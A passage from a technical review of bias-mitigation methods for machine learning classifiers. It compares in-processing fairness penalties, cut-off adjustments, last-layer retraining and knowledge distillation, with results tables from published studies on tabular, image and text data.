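| Compas, race | 0.287 | 0.137 | 0.236 | 0.113 | 0.646 | 0.653 |
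| Credit, sex | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.813 | 0.819 |
| Credit, age | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.813 | 0.818 |

The DPD fell in five of the six tasks, usually by more than half, and accuracy barely changed. The gap in true positive rates fell in only three tasks. On Adult, the gap between men and women more than doubled, probably because 31% of the men in that dataset have a high income but only 11% of the women. Hiding sex from the adversary brings the two groups' rates of positive predictions closer together, which tends to widen the gap in their error rates when outcome rates differ this much.

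That doesn't explain the results on Compas, where the same method on the same data roughly halved both gaps when the sensitive attribute was race but widened both when it was sex.

### Reweighting under a constraint

The best-known way to train under a fairness constraint is exponentiated gradient, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018. It turns the constraint into a series of ordinary training problems:

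1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Measure the gap and compare it with the limit.
3. If the gap is too large, make positive predictions more costly in the group that gets too many and less costly in the group that gets too few. These costs grow exponentially while the breach lasts.
4. Retrain with the new costs, repeat, and combine the classifiers from all the rounds.

The combined model usually picks one of the classifiers at random for each new person. Two identical people can therefore get different predictions, which would be hard to defend in organ allocation. A variant called grid search avoids this by trying a fixed set of penalty weights and keeping the best single model.

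Exponentiated gradient works with any learner that accepts weighted data, including boosted trees. A team that wanted a fairer version of the trees in the liver study could therefore have constrained them directly, without distilling them into a network. However, Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as training ordinary boosted trees. In their tests on US census data, the fairness-aware methods with the best trade-offs were exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with built-in fairness constraints.

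Fairness penalties tend to reduce the gap modestly. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested exponentiated gradient and grid search on synthetic data generated to protect privacy. Both consistently improved fairness and kept accuracy close to that of untreated models, but the remaining gap was larger than with fairness methods on the real data. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with more than two classes.

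### Results on images

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods using the same network design and ten runs each. The tasks were recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), gender in faces (UTKFace), and objects in colour or greyscale pictures (CIFAR-10S). The table shows the equalized odds difference (EOD) for seven of the methods.

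| Method | Family | CelebA, gender | UTKFace, age | UTKFace, race | CIFAR-10S, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | Pre-processing | 0.048 | 0.256 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Oversampling | Pre-processing | 0.438 | 0.755 | 0.068 | 0.108 |
| Adversarial training | In-processing | 0.495 | 0.863 | 0.234 | 0.282 |
| Separate outputs for each group | In-processing | 0.207 | 0.810 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
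| Distillation with a fairness penalty | In-processing | 0.399 | 0.265 | 0.049 | 0.174 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | In-processing | 0.127 | 0.269 | 0.069 | 0.074 |
| Adversarial changes to the image | Post-processing | 0.524 | 0.734 | 0.166 | 0.082 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that pre-processing worked best and post-processing worst. The four pre-processing methods had a lower average EOD than the six in-processing methods in all four tests. But the ranking depends partly on which methods each average includes. Excluding adversarial training lowers the in-processing average on age from 0.46 to 0.38, below the pre-processing average of 0.44. Also excluding oversampling, usually the weakest pre-processing method, puts pre-processing ahead in all four tests again.

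Methods within a family differ by more than this. Giving each group its own output layer produced the lowest EOD of all 13 methods for race and colour, but one of the highest for age. Undersampling, which discards examples until the subgroups are equal in size, was among the best methods in every case. The fairness comparison does not include an untreated model, so these figures rank the methods but do not show how much any of them improved on ordinary training.

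Later work casts doubt on that improvement. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat specialised fairness methods and that no method won on every dataset. Random changes to the training images, a standard way to improve accuracy, raised both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. The researchers selected the ordinary models by a different rule, which may have given them an advantage. But a medical imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues, cited in *OxonFair* (2024), similarly found that the leading in-processing methods did not significantly improve on training without any fairness measure.

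### Could different cut-offs do the same job?

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the common view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it optimises both during training. Cruz and Hardt argue that this view rests on unfair comparisons. Researchers often gave post-processing a weaker starting model. They also required it to equalise error rates exactly but allowed competing methods to leave a small gap, which made it easier for those methods to stay accurate.

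Their remedy, "unprocessing", removes a model's fairness treatment as far as cut-offs can. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Train many models, with and without fairness methods.
2. For each model, choose the group-specific cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Select the single most accurate model.
4. Reset its cut-offs to get the highest accuracy at each permitted size of EOD.
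5. Compare the results with all the original models on new data.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets with up to 2.3 million rows. In the main experiments, they paired four types of model with five fairness methods and tried 50 random settings of each combination. The one selected model, with its cut-offs changed, matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

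If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's risk, then in theory changing the cut-offs is close to the best way to equalise error rates, and a fairness penalty can't do much better with the same information. Boosted trees probably come close to such estimates on large tabular datasets.

Fairness-aware training can still be useful, even on tabular data. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model in step 3 came from a fairness method. These methods helped by producing better risk scores, possibly because they use more computing power, while fairness came from the cut-offs applied afterwards.

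The result also has limits that matter for two-stage debiasing. Cruz and Hardt tested exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM, but not adversarial training or a gap penalty on a neural network. They looked only at error rates, whereas the penalties in the liver study target demographic parity. They also left images and text to future work. The image study by Yang and colleagues doesn't address the question for images, because its post-processing methods alter the pictures rather than the cut-offs.

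Post-processing requires knowing each new person's group, which *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* (2022) calls a major drawback. A hospital may have that information but be unable or unwilling to apply a different standard to each race. Cut-offs also produce yes/no decisions, but an allocation system that ranks patients needs scores.

Even so, boosted trees with group-specific cut-offs would be a strong alternative to the two-step liver network, because the trees had the higher AUC and changing the cut-offs would not change their AUC.

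### When a penalty works only on the training data

A fairness penalty can only act on a gap between groups that appears in the training data. An over-parameterised network has enough parameters to memorise its training examples, so it can eventually get all of them right. Its training error is then zero in every group, and a penalty on differences in error rates has no effect. The network still makes mistakes on new people, and it may make more of them in one group than in another.

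Veldanda and colleagues demonstrated this with MinDiff by training networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA. In that dataset, 15% of the people are blond and only 6% of those are men, so ordinary models miss a far larger share of blond men than of blond women. The gap below is the difference between those two miss rates on new photographs, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Penalty weight | Overall error | Gap in miss rates |
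|---|---|---|---|
| Small (width 5) | 0 | 4.7% | 48.8 points |
| Small (width 5) | 1.5 | 5.5% | 37.1 points |
| Large (width 64) | 0 | 5.0% | 42.5 points |
| Large (width 64) | 1.5 | 5.4% | 41.6 points |

The penalty cut the small network's gap by almost 12 points but made no clear difference to the large network's gap. A large network fitted its training data perfectly after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, and its training gap reached zero at the same point.

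Demographic parity is an exception because even perfect predictions leave a parity gap when outcome rates differ between groups, so a parity penalty stays active. The liver study uses penalties of this kind, which memorisation can't switch off in the same way. However, the balance they produce on the training patients may not carry over to new ones.

Cherepanova and colleagues had earlier reported that penalties could make matters worse, but their more reliable figures show little evidence of serious harm. They trained a large network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its AUC for men and women. On the validation set, which has about 44,700 images, the average gap was 0.007 without a penalty, 0.007 with an equalized odds penalty and 0.011 with a parity penalty. On the test set, the gaps were 0.047, 0.087 and 0.076, but that set has only 234 images. The penalties didn't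 reduce the gap on the validation set, but it was already tiny without them, and neither penalty directly targets a difference in AUC.

One penalty, on the difference in average loss, narrowed the gap between men and women on the test set from 0.047 to 0.028, but it widened the differences between age groups. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, in which a model meets a target for one set of groups at the expense of groups the penalty ignores.

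How well a fairness penalty works depends on the amount of data with group labels as well as the size of the network. In *FRAPPE* (2023), MinDiff kept the fairness gap low on both training and test data from the Adult dataset when group labels were plentiful. When only 0.1% of the training data had group labels, the training gap vanished but the test gap grew as training went on.

There are several remedies:

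- **Stop early.** Veldanda and colleagues ended training when the task loss on separate validation data stopped improving, before the network had memorised the training examples.
- **Keep the task loss above zero.** A technique called flooding replaces the task loss L with |L − b| + b. When L falls below the chosen level b, training pushes it back up, so some errors remain for the penalty to act on.
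- **Train fewer parameters.** Mao and colleagues proposed fine-tuning only the last layer in response to this overfitting. Penalising the whole network on held-out data had not solved the problem, because a large network can overfit those data too.
- **Set cut-offs on validation data.** This is the approach in *OxonFair*. Error rates on training data look too good after overfitting, and a handful of cut-offs leaves much less room to overfit again.

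Early stopping and flooding both worked well with MinDiff on CelebA. Veldanda and colleagues adjusted each model's cut-offs until the gap in miss rates was at most ten points, then compared the models' errors. The large network's error was 5.8% without MinDiff, 6.1% with MinDiff alone, and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either early stopping or flooding. On a second dataset, of birds, flooding helped only slightly, so the best remedy depends on the data.

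These figures also bear on Cruz and Hardt's argument. With early stopping, the error after adjusting the cut-offs fell from 5.5% to 4.8% and then 4.7% as the penalty weight rose from 0.5 to 1.0 and 1.5. If adjusting cut-offs could do everything the penalty does, a larger weight should not have helped. On images, where a network's scores may be far from the best possible, a penalty can apparently improve the model in a way that adjusting cut-offs alone can't.

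### How often do these methods work, and at what cost?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the broadest estimate of success rates. They applied 17 methods from all three families to eight tabular tasks and seven types of model, and repeated each combination 50 times. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases on average. The figure was 59% for demographic parity, 52% for the gap in true positive rates and 24% for the gap in overall error rates. Many methods target only one of these measures, so the average understates how often a method improves the measure it targets.

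Only four of the 17 entries were purely in-processing. Of these, only Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty to the loss much as two-stage debiasing does, improved fairness significantly in more than half of its cases. Adversarial training ranked below average on most of the fairness measures.

Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases, and many of these drops were "large" effects. A "large" effect can still be a small drop in accuracy, because the researchers judged the size of an effect against the variation between repeated runs. If the runs differ very little, a drop of half a percentage point counts as large. In the tests by Li and colleagues, adversarial training changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.7 points. Averaged over all eight traditional methods, the DPD fell in every task. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, it fell from 0.181 to 0.108, while accuracy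 fell from 84.9% to 83.4%.

A small drop in accuracy can also be a larger loss than it looks. About 75% of the people in the Adult dataset have a low income, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is already 75% accurate. A fall from 84.9% to 83.4% therefore removes about 15% of the model's improvement over that baseline.

Making a model worse at random can also shrink the gap between groups, so a fairness method should do better than that. Chen and colleagues created a baseline by replacing a random share of an untreated model's predictions with the most common outcome. Model 1 from the earlier invented example has a DPD of 0.28 and an accuracy of 86%. Replacing a random half of its predictions with "no" would cut the DPD to 0.14 and the accuracy to 73%, so a fairness method that leaves the same gap should be more than 73% accurate. In their tests, the most reliable method, a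 simple reweighting of the data before training, either beat the baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. The least reliable, a form of post-processing, did so in 13%.

The choice of fairness measure can reverse a ranking of methods. The method that ranked first in that study for demographic parity ranked fifteenth for the gap in overall error rates. Yang and colleagues reported that, for images, a method that does well on one measure tends to do well on the others. But they pooled all their datasets to calculate the correlations, and some datasets have large gaps on nearly every measure, which makes the measures look more alike than they are.

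Even within a single dataset, which method is fairer can depend on the metric. For age in UTKFace, distillation with a fairness penalty and a method that balances the training objective across groups had almost the same EOD (0.265 and 0.267). The distillation method had a smaller gap in positive predictions (0.052 compared with 0.145) but a larger gap in true positive rates (0.185 compared with 0.056).

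## Why might a single penalty in the final stage not be enough?

A fairness penalty works by changing parameters, so a penalty in the final stage can act only on the parameters that this stage still trains. If an earlier stage produced a component that scores groups differently, and the final stage freezes or barely changes it, the gap remains in that component and the rest of the model has to offset it. This is the main argument for penalising the earlier stage too. The main argument against doing so is that biased networks often still contain the features a fair classifier needs, so a final repair that takes little compute can be enough.

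### Cancelling a frozen gap

Take a model that combines two scores in the same way as the liver-transplant network:

ŷ = σ(w₁ × a + w₂ × b)

In this invented example, a is a frozen score that averages +0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The score b comes from a branch that is still training, and it averages zero in both groups. With both weights at 1, a person with average scores gets a prediction of 0.62 in group A and 0.38 in group B. Before σ, the gap between the groups' average totals is

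gap = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × (average b in A − average b in B)

Training can reduce this gap by shrinking w₁. At w₁ = 0.2, the two predictions are 0.52 and 0.48. But w₁ also scales the useful part of a. Suppose two people in the same group have values of a that differ by 2. At w₁ = 1, the model gives one of them 7.4 times the odds of the other, and at w₁ = 0.2, only 1.5 times. Closing the gap completely this way requires setting w₁ to zero, which discards everything the frozen branch learned.

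Training can also make b carry the opposite signal, with an average of −0.5 in group A and +0.5 in group B. The gap is then zero and a keeps its full weight. This works only if b's inputs contain information about which group a person belongs to. Otherwise, b has the same average in both groups, and training can reduce the gap only by shrinking w₁.

If the inputs reveal the group imperfectly, the branch shifts some people's predictions in the wrong direction. Suppose it identifies the group correctly 80% of the time. Its shift then has to be 0.83 instead of 0.5 to make up for the errors. A typical member of group B whom it mistakes for a member of group A now gets a prediction of 0.21, down from 0.38. The group averages match, but this person's prediction is further from group A's than before.

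### Do networks really encode the group?

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that penalised networks do something very similar. They trained networks to predict attributes such as smiling from CelebA photographs, using a penalty on the squared parity gap at 12 different weights. They then froze each network and tested how well a linear classifier could recover the protected attribute from its last-layer features. A larger penalty was associated with better recovery in 71 of 72 pairs of attributes, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. In one case, the classifier identified gender with 98% accuracy.

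They also built the compensation by hand. They trained a network with two outputs, a task score f and a guess g at the person's group, and combined them as

F = f + a₁ × g + a₂

If g is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, then a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 0.5 give the shifts in the example above. On some tasks, this formula closely reproduced the decisions of the penalised networks. The formula in effect applies a different cut-off to each group, based on a guess at each person's group.

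Lipton and others proved that the most accurate classifier within a given limit on the demographic parity gap uses group-specific cut-offs. So if the trainable branch can infer the group well, a frozen gap in average scores need not reduce accuracy much.

A single penalty in the final stage may still be legally unacceptable. US law prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, and Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks with parity penalties are likely to be unlawful in many settings for a similar reason. EU law is less strict.

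An early penalty may not avoid this problem. The networks in these experiments were trainable throughout and still came to encode the group more strongly. The distillation penalty in the liver study also compares averages, so the student could satisfy it in the same way. Removing group information from the features requires a different method, such as an adversary that takes those features as input. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their finding to apply to such methods, which typically lose more accuracy.

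### When the early stage discards information

The final stage can cancel a shift in the averages relatively easily, but a feature that the early stage never passed on is harder to recover. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a finished predictor can fail badly in that case.

Their construction can be illustrated with loans. Half of all applicants repay. An applicant's group matches the outcome 90% of the time, and their credit history matches it 80% of the time, independently of the group once the outcome is known. A model that must give a yes/no answer with as few errors as possible will use the group alone. A later correction that uses only this answer and the group can equalise the error rates only by ignoring both, which leaves it wrong half the time. A fair model that used credit history would be wrong only 20%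 of the time.

The failure depends on what the first stage passes on. The best possible risk score still reveals a person's credit history, because it is 0.97 or 0.69 in one group and 0.31 or 0.03 in the other, depending on that history. A later correction can therefore work, as Hardt and colleagues had shown. But Woodworth and colleagues also proved that the problem returns when the first model can use only a few features, even if it outputs a score. Distillation could similarly drop a weaker but fairer feature, since a student network is often smaller than its teacher.

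Their remedy is to train under a fairness constraint and then correct the outputs using fresh data. They proved that training under the constraint alone does not make the best use of limited data, while the two steps together are close to optimal. This is a theoretical case for intervening twice, although the second step corrects the outputs rather than adding another penalty. They also showed that finding the best classifier under such a constraint is computationally intractable in general.

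### Practical reasons to intervene early

Sometimes group labels exist only for the early stage, but they can still help later. *FairSplit* (2026) restricts prediction to a fairer part of a network's features. It froze three large image models and trained a small layer on top to find those features while predicting whether people in CelebA had high cheekbones. A new classifier then used the same features to predict age without gender labels. Every fairness measure improved for all three models, and the new classifier kept at least 95% of the average precision of ordinary training.

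Retraining an early stage can be expensive, and it may be impossible if the original data are no longer available. A team building that stage therefore has a reason to address fairness while training it, whereas a team that inherits a finished model has an incentive to find a repair that can be applied at a later stage.

Ding and colleagues had a more specific reason for their design: decision trees are not differentiable. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, showed that this does not rule out fairness constraints in boosted trees. A tree's splits do jump, but boosting never needs their slope. It only needs to know how the loss changes when a person's predicted score changes, and each new tree then learns to make that change. FairGBM repeats three steps:

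1. Calculate how each person's score should change to reduce the task loss and any breach of the fairness constraints. Smooth approximations stand in for error rates here.
2. Fit a new tree to those changes and add it to the model.
3. Measure the actual gap in error rates or positive predictions. Give a constraint more weight if the model breaches it and less if it does not.

Each constraint compares one group with the group that has the highest rate, so opposite gaps in two minority groups can't cancel each other out as they can in the liver study's penalty.

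Cruz and colleagues tested this on US census data with 1.6 million rows, predicting whether people earn more than $50,000. On a scale where 100% means equal false negative rates for men and women, fairness rose from 74.6% with ordinary boosted trees to 99.3%. Accuracy went from 81.1% to 81.7%, a difference within the normal variation between models. Training took 2.1 times as long, compared with 21.7 times for exponentiated gradient.

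Another task was to detect fraud in bank account applications without wrongly blocking one age group more than another. With a limit of 5% on wrongly blocked customers, the model caught 65.9% of fraud, compared with 61.1% for ordinary trees. Its fairness score was 87.5%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary trees, though the ordinary trees' score varied a lot.

The differentiability argument therefore applies only to a teacher that nobody can retrain, such as a supplier's finished model. Ding and colleagues also chose a network for how it handles categorical features, and FairGBM does not affect that reason.

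### Biased networks often contain the right features

If the final stage trains every parameter, the early stage supplies only a starting point, and the final penalty can change everything that the early penalty could. The starting point can still affect where training ends up, but the gap left by the early stage need not persist.

Research on spurious correlations makes an even stronger case against early intervention, because it suggests that training the last layer alone can be enough. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally on biased data. They then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. A group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

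The table compares this with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst and needs group labels for all the training data. The two text tasks are judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI) and detecting toxic comments (CivilComments).

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, new last layer |
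|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new last layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets, so the frozen features must have contained most of the information needed. In a more extreme test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds even though it relied mainly on the background. Pretraining on a large, general collection of images probably helped.

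These results concern spurious correlations, which do not always accompany gaps between demographic groups. Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence on those gaps by applying the same idea with a fairness penalty. They trained a new last layer on balanced data, using 6,276 CelebA images instead of the full training set of 162,770. The table gives averages over 20 runs for predicting blond hair in CelebA and age in UTKFace, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

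| What the fairness stage trains | CelebA EOD, training | CelebA EOD, test | CelebA accuracy, test | UTKFace EOD, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 | 0.141 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 | 0.152 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 | 0.104 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 | 0.140 |
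| Last layer, balanced data, with penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 | 0.026 |

Applying the penalty to the whole network led it to overfit the training data. The last layer overfits less easily because it has fewer parameters. On UTKFace, however, the penalty made little difference without balanced data, and the gap was four times as large with balanced data alone as with both.

The comparison between the first and last rows changes the number of trainable parameters, the balance of the data and the amount of data all at once. In further experiments, Mao and colleagues retrained other blocks of layers on the balanced data with the penalty. Retraining any block except the input layer reduced the overfitting, and retraining an early block usually worked best. The last layer is therefore not a uniquely good place to intervene, though retraining it takes little compute.

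### What makes last-layer retraining work, and where it fails

*Last Layer Re-Training* inspired a lot of follow-up work, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls the approach the state of the art for worst-group performance. To investigate why it works, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and it brought no real improvement when the two were equally unbalanced.

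They also found that a last layer trained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. This supports the case against early intervention, because the biased early training did little lasting harm. But it also means the repair depends on balanced data, which usually requires group labels.

Sometimes the features themselves are inadequate. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new last layer could identify the vehicle well if the digit had predicted it 99% of the time during training, but not if the digit had predicted it perfectly. They also tried to make an image classifier rely more on shape than on texture. Retraining the last layer raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network from scratch on images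 without the usual textures produced 81.4%.

Similar problems can occur with medical images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. After last-layer retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. The benign lesions without a patch became the least accurate group, so the lowest accuracy in any group rose by only 13 points.

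Le and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the new last layer could keep the lesion neurons and ignore the patch neurons. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one. A last layer can change the weight of such a neuron, but it can't separate the neuron's two signals. The evidence comes from heat maps of a few examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

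If the bias is in the features, debiasing has to change them, but it can still happen late in training. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each parameter contributes to bias and to correct predictions. It then adjusts the feature layers, making larger changes to the parameters that contribute mostly to bias, and finally retrains the classification layer. This takes a few passes through a dataset no more than a quarter the size of the original. On skin images and chest X-rays, Yan and colleagues report better fairness and diagnostic performance than nine other methods. Features that mix biased and useful information are therefore a reason to train more than the last layer, but not necessarily a reason to add a penalty at the start.

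### When early bias should be hard to undo

A frozen component limits the final stage more when it passes on less information. The networks in the last-layer experiments pass on hundreds of features, so a new layer can keep some and drop others. The distilled network in the liver-transplant model passes on only one score per patient, so an early penalty could help most there if that network is frozen.

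A final penalty cannot restore information that the early stage discarded, unless the final stage also sees the original inputs. An early constraint can prevent this loss in cases like the loan example, because it makes credit history more useful to the model than group membership.

A short final stage can also leave early bias in place. If each pass through the data removed a tenth of the remaining gap, 73% would remain after three passes and 35% after ten. This matters most when the final stage makes small adjustments to a whole network. A new last layer starts from scratch and trains quickly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one in minutes on a single graphics processor with 1.2 million images. In the liver study, both stages ran for ten passes with the same step size, so the final stage was not unusually short.

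The size of the smallest group often limits a correction made in the final stage. Mao and colleagues could use only 1,569 CelebA images for each combination of gender and hair colour, because their source data had no more images of blond men. In a liver transplant dataset of more than 160,000 patients, the smallest of the seven main racial groups had only about 58 graft failures, so a subset balanced by race and outcome would contain about 812 patients. An early penalty that used the same records would face the same shortage, so scarce group labels are a reason to intervene early only when the early stage has more of them.

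## Does a student model inherit its teacher's bias?

A student model usually inherits part of its teacher's bias. In most experiments, the student treats groups less equally than its teacher does, but it can still be fairer than the same small network trained on the true labels without a teacher. Studies that seem to contradict each other often compare the distilled student with different models.

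Suppose that a teacher has a gap of 4 points between two groups and an ordinary student has a gap of 8. Distillation can then have three outcomes:

- **Inheritance.** The distilled student's gap is close to 4, because it has picked up the teacher's behaviour, including the bias that remains.
- **Lost fairness.** The gap is close to 8. The student may match the teacher's accuracy, but it treats groups as a small network would have done anyway.
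- **New bias.** The gap is 10, which is worse than either of the other models.

Comparing the distilled student only with its teacher doesn't show whether the student lost the teacher's fairness or gained new bias. Whether inheritance helps also depends on the teacher. If the teacher had a gap of 8 and the ordinary student a gap of 4, copying the teacher would widen the student's gap.

### Fairer students at higher temperatures

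Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained all three kinds of model, with five random starts for each. On the CelebA photographs, the networks predicted whether a person was smiling or wearing glasses. The two groups were people labelled young and people not labelled young, and the second group made up 22% of the training images for the smiling task. The teacher had 50 layers and the student had 18. The table gives the equalized odds difference (EOD) and demographic parity difference (DPD) in percentage points.

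| Model | Smiling EOD | Smiling DPD | Glasses EOD | Glasses DPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.69 | 9.41 | 1.18 | 2.14 |
| Ordinary student | 6.11 | 10.60 | 1.76 | 3.21 |
| Distilled, temperature 1 | 6.02 | 9.97 | 1.69 | 2.73 |
| Distilled, temperature 10 | 4.98 | 8.86 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Distilled, temperature 20 | 5.12 | 9.28 | 1.44 | 2.14 |
| Distilled, temperature 40 | 6.05 | 10.12 | 1.71 | 2.95 |

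Distillation barely changed the EOD for smiling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, it removed about 80% of the gap in EOD between the ordinary student and the teacher, and the distilled student's DPD was lower than the teacher's.

They found larger improvements on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that the models classified as toxic or non-toxic. The teacher was BERT, a widely used language model, and the student was DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. The groups were posts that mention gender (or race) and posts that don't, so the results concern the content of the posts rather than the identity of their authors.

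| Model | Gender EOD | Gender DPD | Race EOD | Race DPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| Ordinary student | 4.79 | 2.87 | 6.41 | 3.16 |
| Distilled, temperature 1 | 4.35 | 2.74 | 6.18 | 3.02 |
| Distilled, temperature 9 | 1.28 | 0.76 | 2.99 | 1.16 |

At a temperature of 9, the student beat its teacher on three of the four measures. The exception was the EOD for race, which was less than half the ordinary student's but more than twice the teacher's.

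The reported standard deviations are rarely above 0.1 points, which is surprisingly small given that Han and colleagues found that fairness often varied a lot between repeated runs. But the trend is consistent across tasks and measures, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Much of this looks like inheritance. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou counted the classes on which two models' relative accuracy differed significantly. As the temperature rose from 2 to 10, the count fell from 314 to 86 between the distilled student and its teacher, and rose from 77 to 408 between the distilled student and the ordinary student. A higher temperature therefore made the distilled student more like its teacher, which was always fairer than the ordinary student in the fairness tests. With a teacher less fair than the ordinary student, a higher temperature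 might well make the distilled student less fair.

Some students were fairer than their teachers, which inheritance can't explain. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest that the teacher's knowledge helps the student attend to demographic attributes, but they didn't test this.

The improvement reversed at temperatures of 20 to 40 on CelebA and on Trifeature, a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. The researchers think this happens because very high temperatures make the teacher's targets almost uniform. If a teacher gives a 95% probability that someone is smiling, a temperature of 10 softens it to 57% and a temperature of 40 softens it to 52%.

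That explanation may be incomplete. Hinton and colleagues recommended multiplying the distillation loss by the square of the temperature, which lets even nearly uniform targets transmit the teacher's logits. The paper's loss formula doesn't show this factor. The temperature at which fairness starts to worsen may therefore depend on implementation details, and 10 isn't a safe default for other systems.

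### Students that lose their teacher's debiasing

Cheng and colleagues asked whether a student keeps the benefit of its teacher's debiasing. The bias they studied is reliance on spurious correlations. For example, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to predict that it does when the two share many words. They applied eight debiasing methods, as well as ordinary training, to four families of models in five sizes. They tested each model on ordinary data and on hard data, where the spurious correlations don't hold.

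Each student was trained in two ways with the same debiasing method, once alone and once with a teacher. The table shows average differences in points. The first three columns of figures compare teachers with distilled students, and the last compares distilled students with those trained alone.

| Distillation | Ordinary data | Hard data | Spurious gap | Spurious gap, distilled vs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
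| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| With better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Through intermediate sizes | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Starting from teacher weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |

Students were clearly more biased than their teachers. But students trained without a teacher were nearly as biased as distilled ones, so most of the 12.7-point difference between students and teachers probably comes from the students being small. Distilled students mainly lost fairness that their teachers had, and distillation added a little new bias. They did better than students trained without a teacher on ordinary data and about the same on hard data, which widened the gap between their ordinary and hard scores.

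The spurious gap figures warrant caution. The gap is performance on ordinary data minus performance on hard data, so a student that is 5.1 points worse on ordinary data and 7.3 points worse on hard data should have a gap only 2.2 points wider. Even averaging the absolute differences couldn't give more than 5.1 + 7.3 = 12.4, and the paper doesn't explain how it reached 12.7. The hard-data results are easier to interpret and rank the three remedies in the same order as the gap figures.

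#### Why the debiasing doesn't transfer

Cheng and colleagues offer several explanations, with evidence of varying strength.

**A student can differ from its teacher in ways that don't show up on the training data.** Distillation rewards a student for matching its teacher on training examples. The shortcut works on most of those examples, so a student can match its teacher's answers by relying on the shortcut, even when the teacher has a better reason for them. The researchers found that students' internal activity resembled their teachers' on ordinary data, but the resemblance weakened in the middle and later layers on hard data. The models' final answers support this pattern less consistently. Students of the largest teachers agreed with them more on ordinary data, but the smallest students agreed with their teachers more on hard data.

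**The student is too small.** Teachers and students of similar size differed least in spurious gap. Under ordinary training, the difference for the smallest students rose from 6.5 points with a medium teacher to 8.1 with a larger one. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a more biased student, but the difference would also grow if the larger teacher was less biased and the student hadn't changed.

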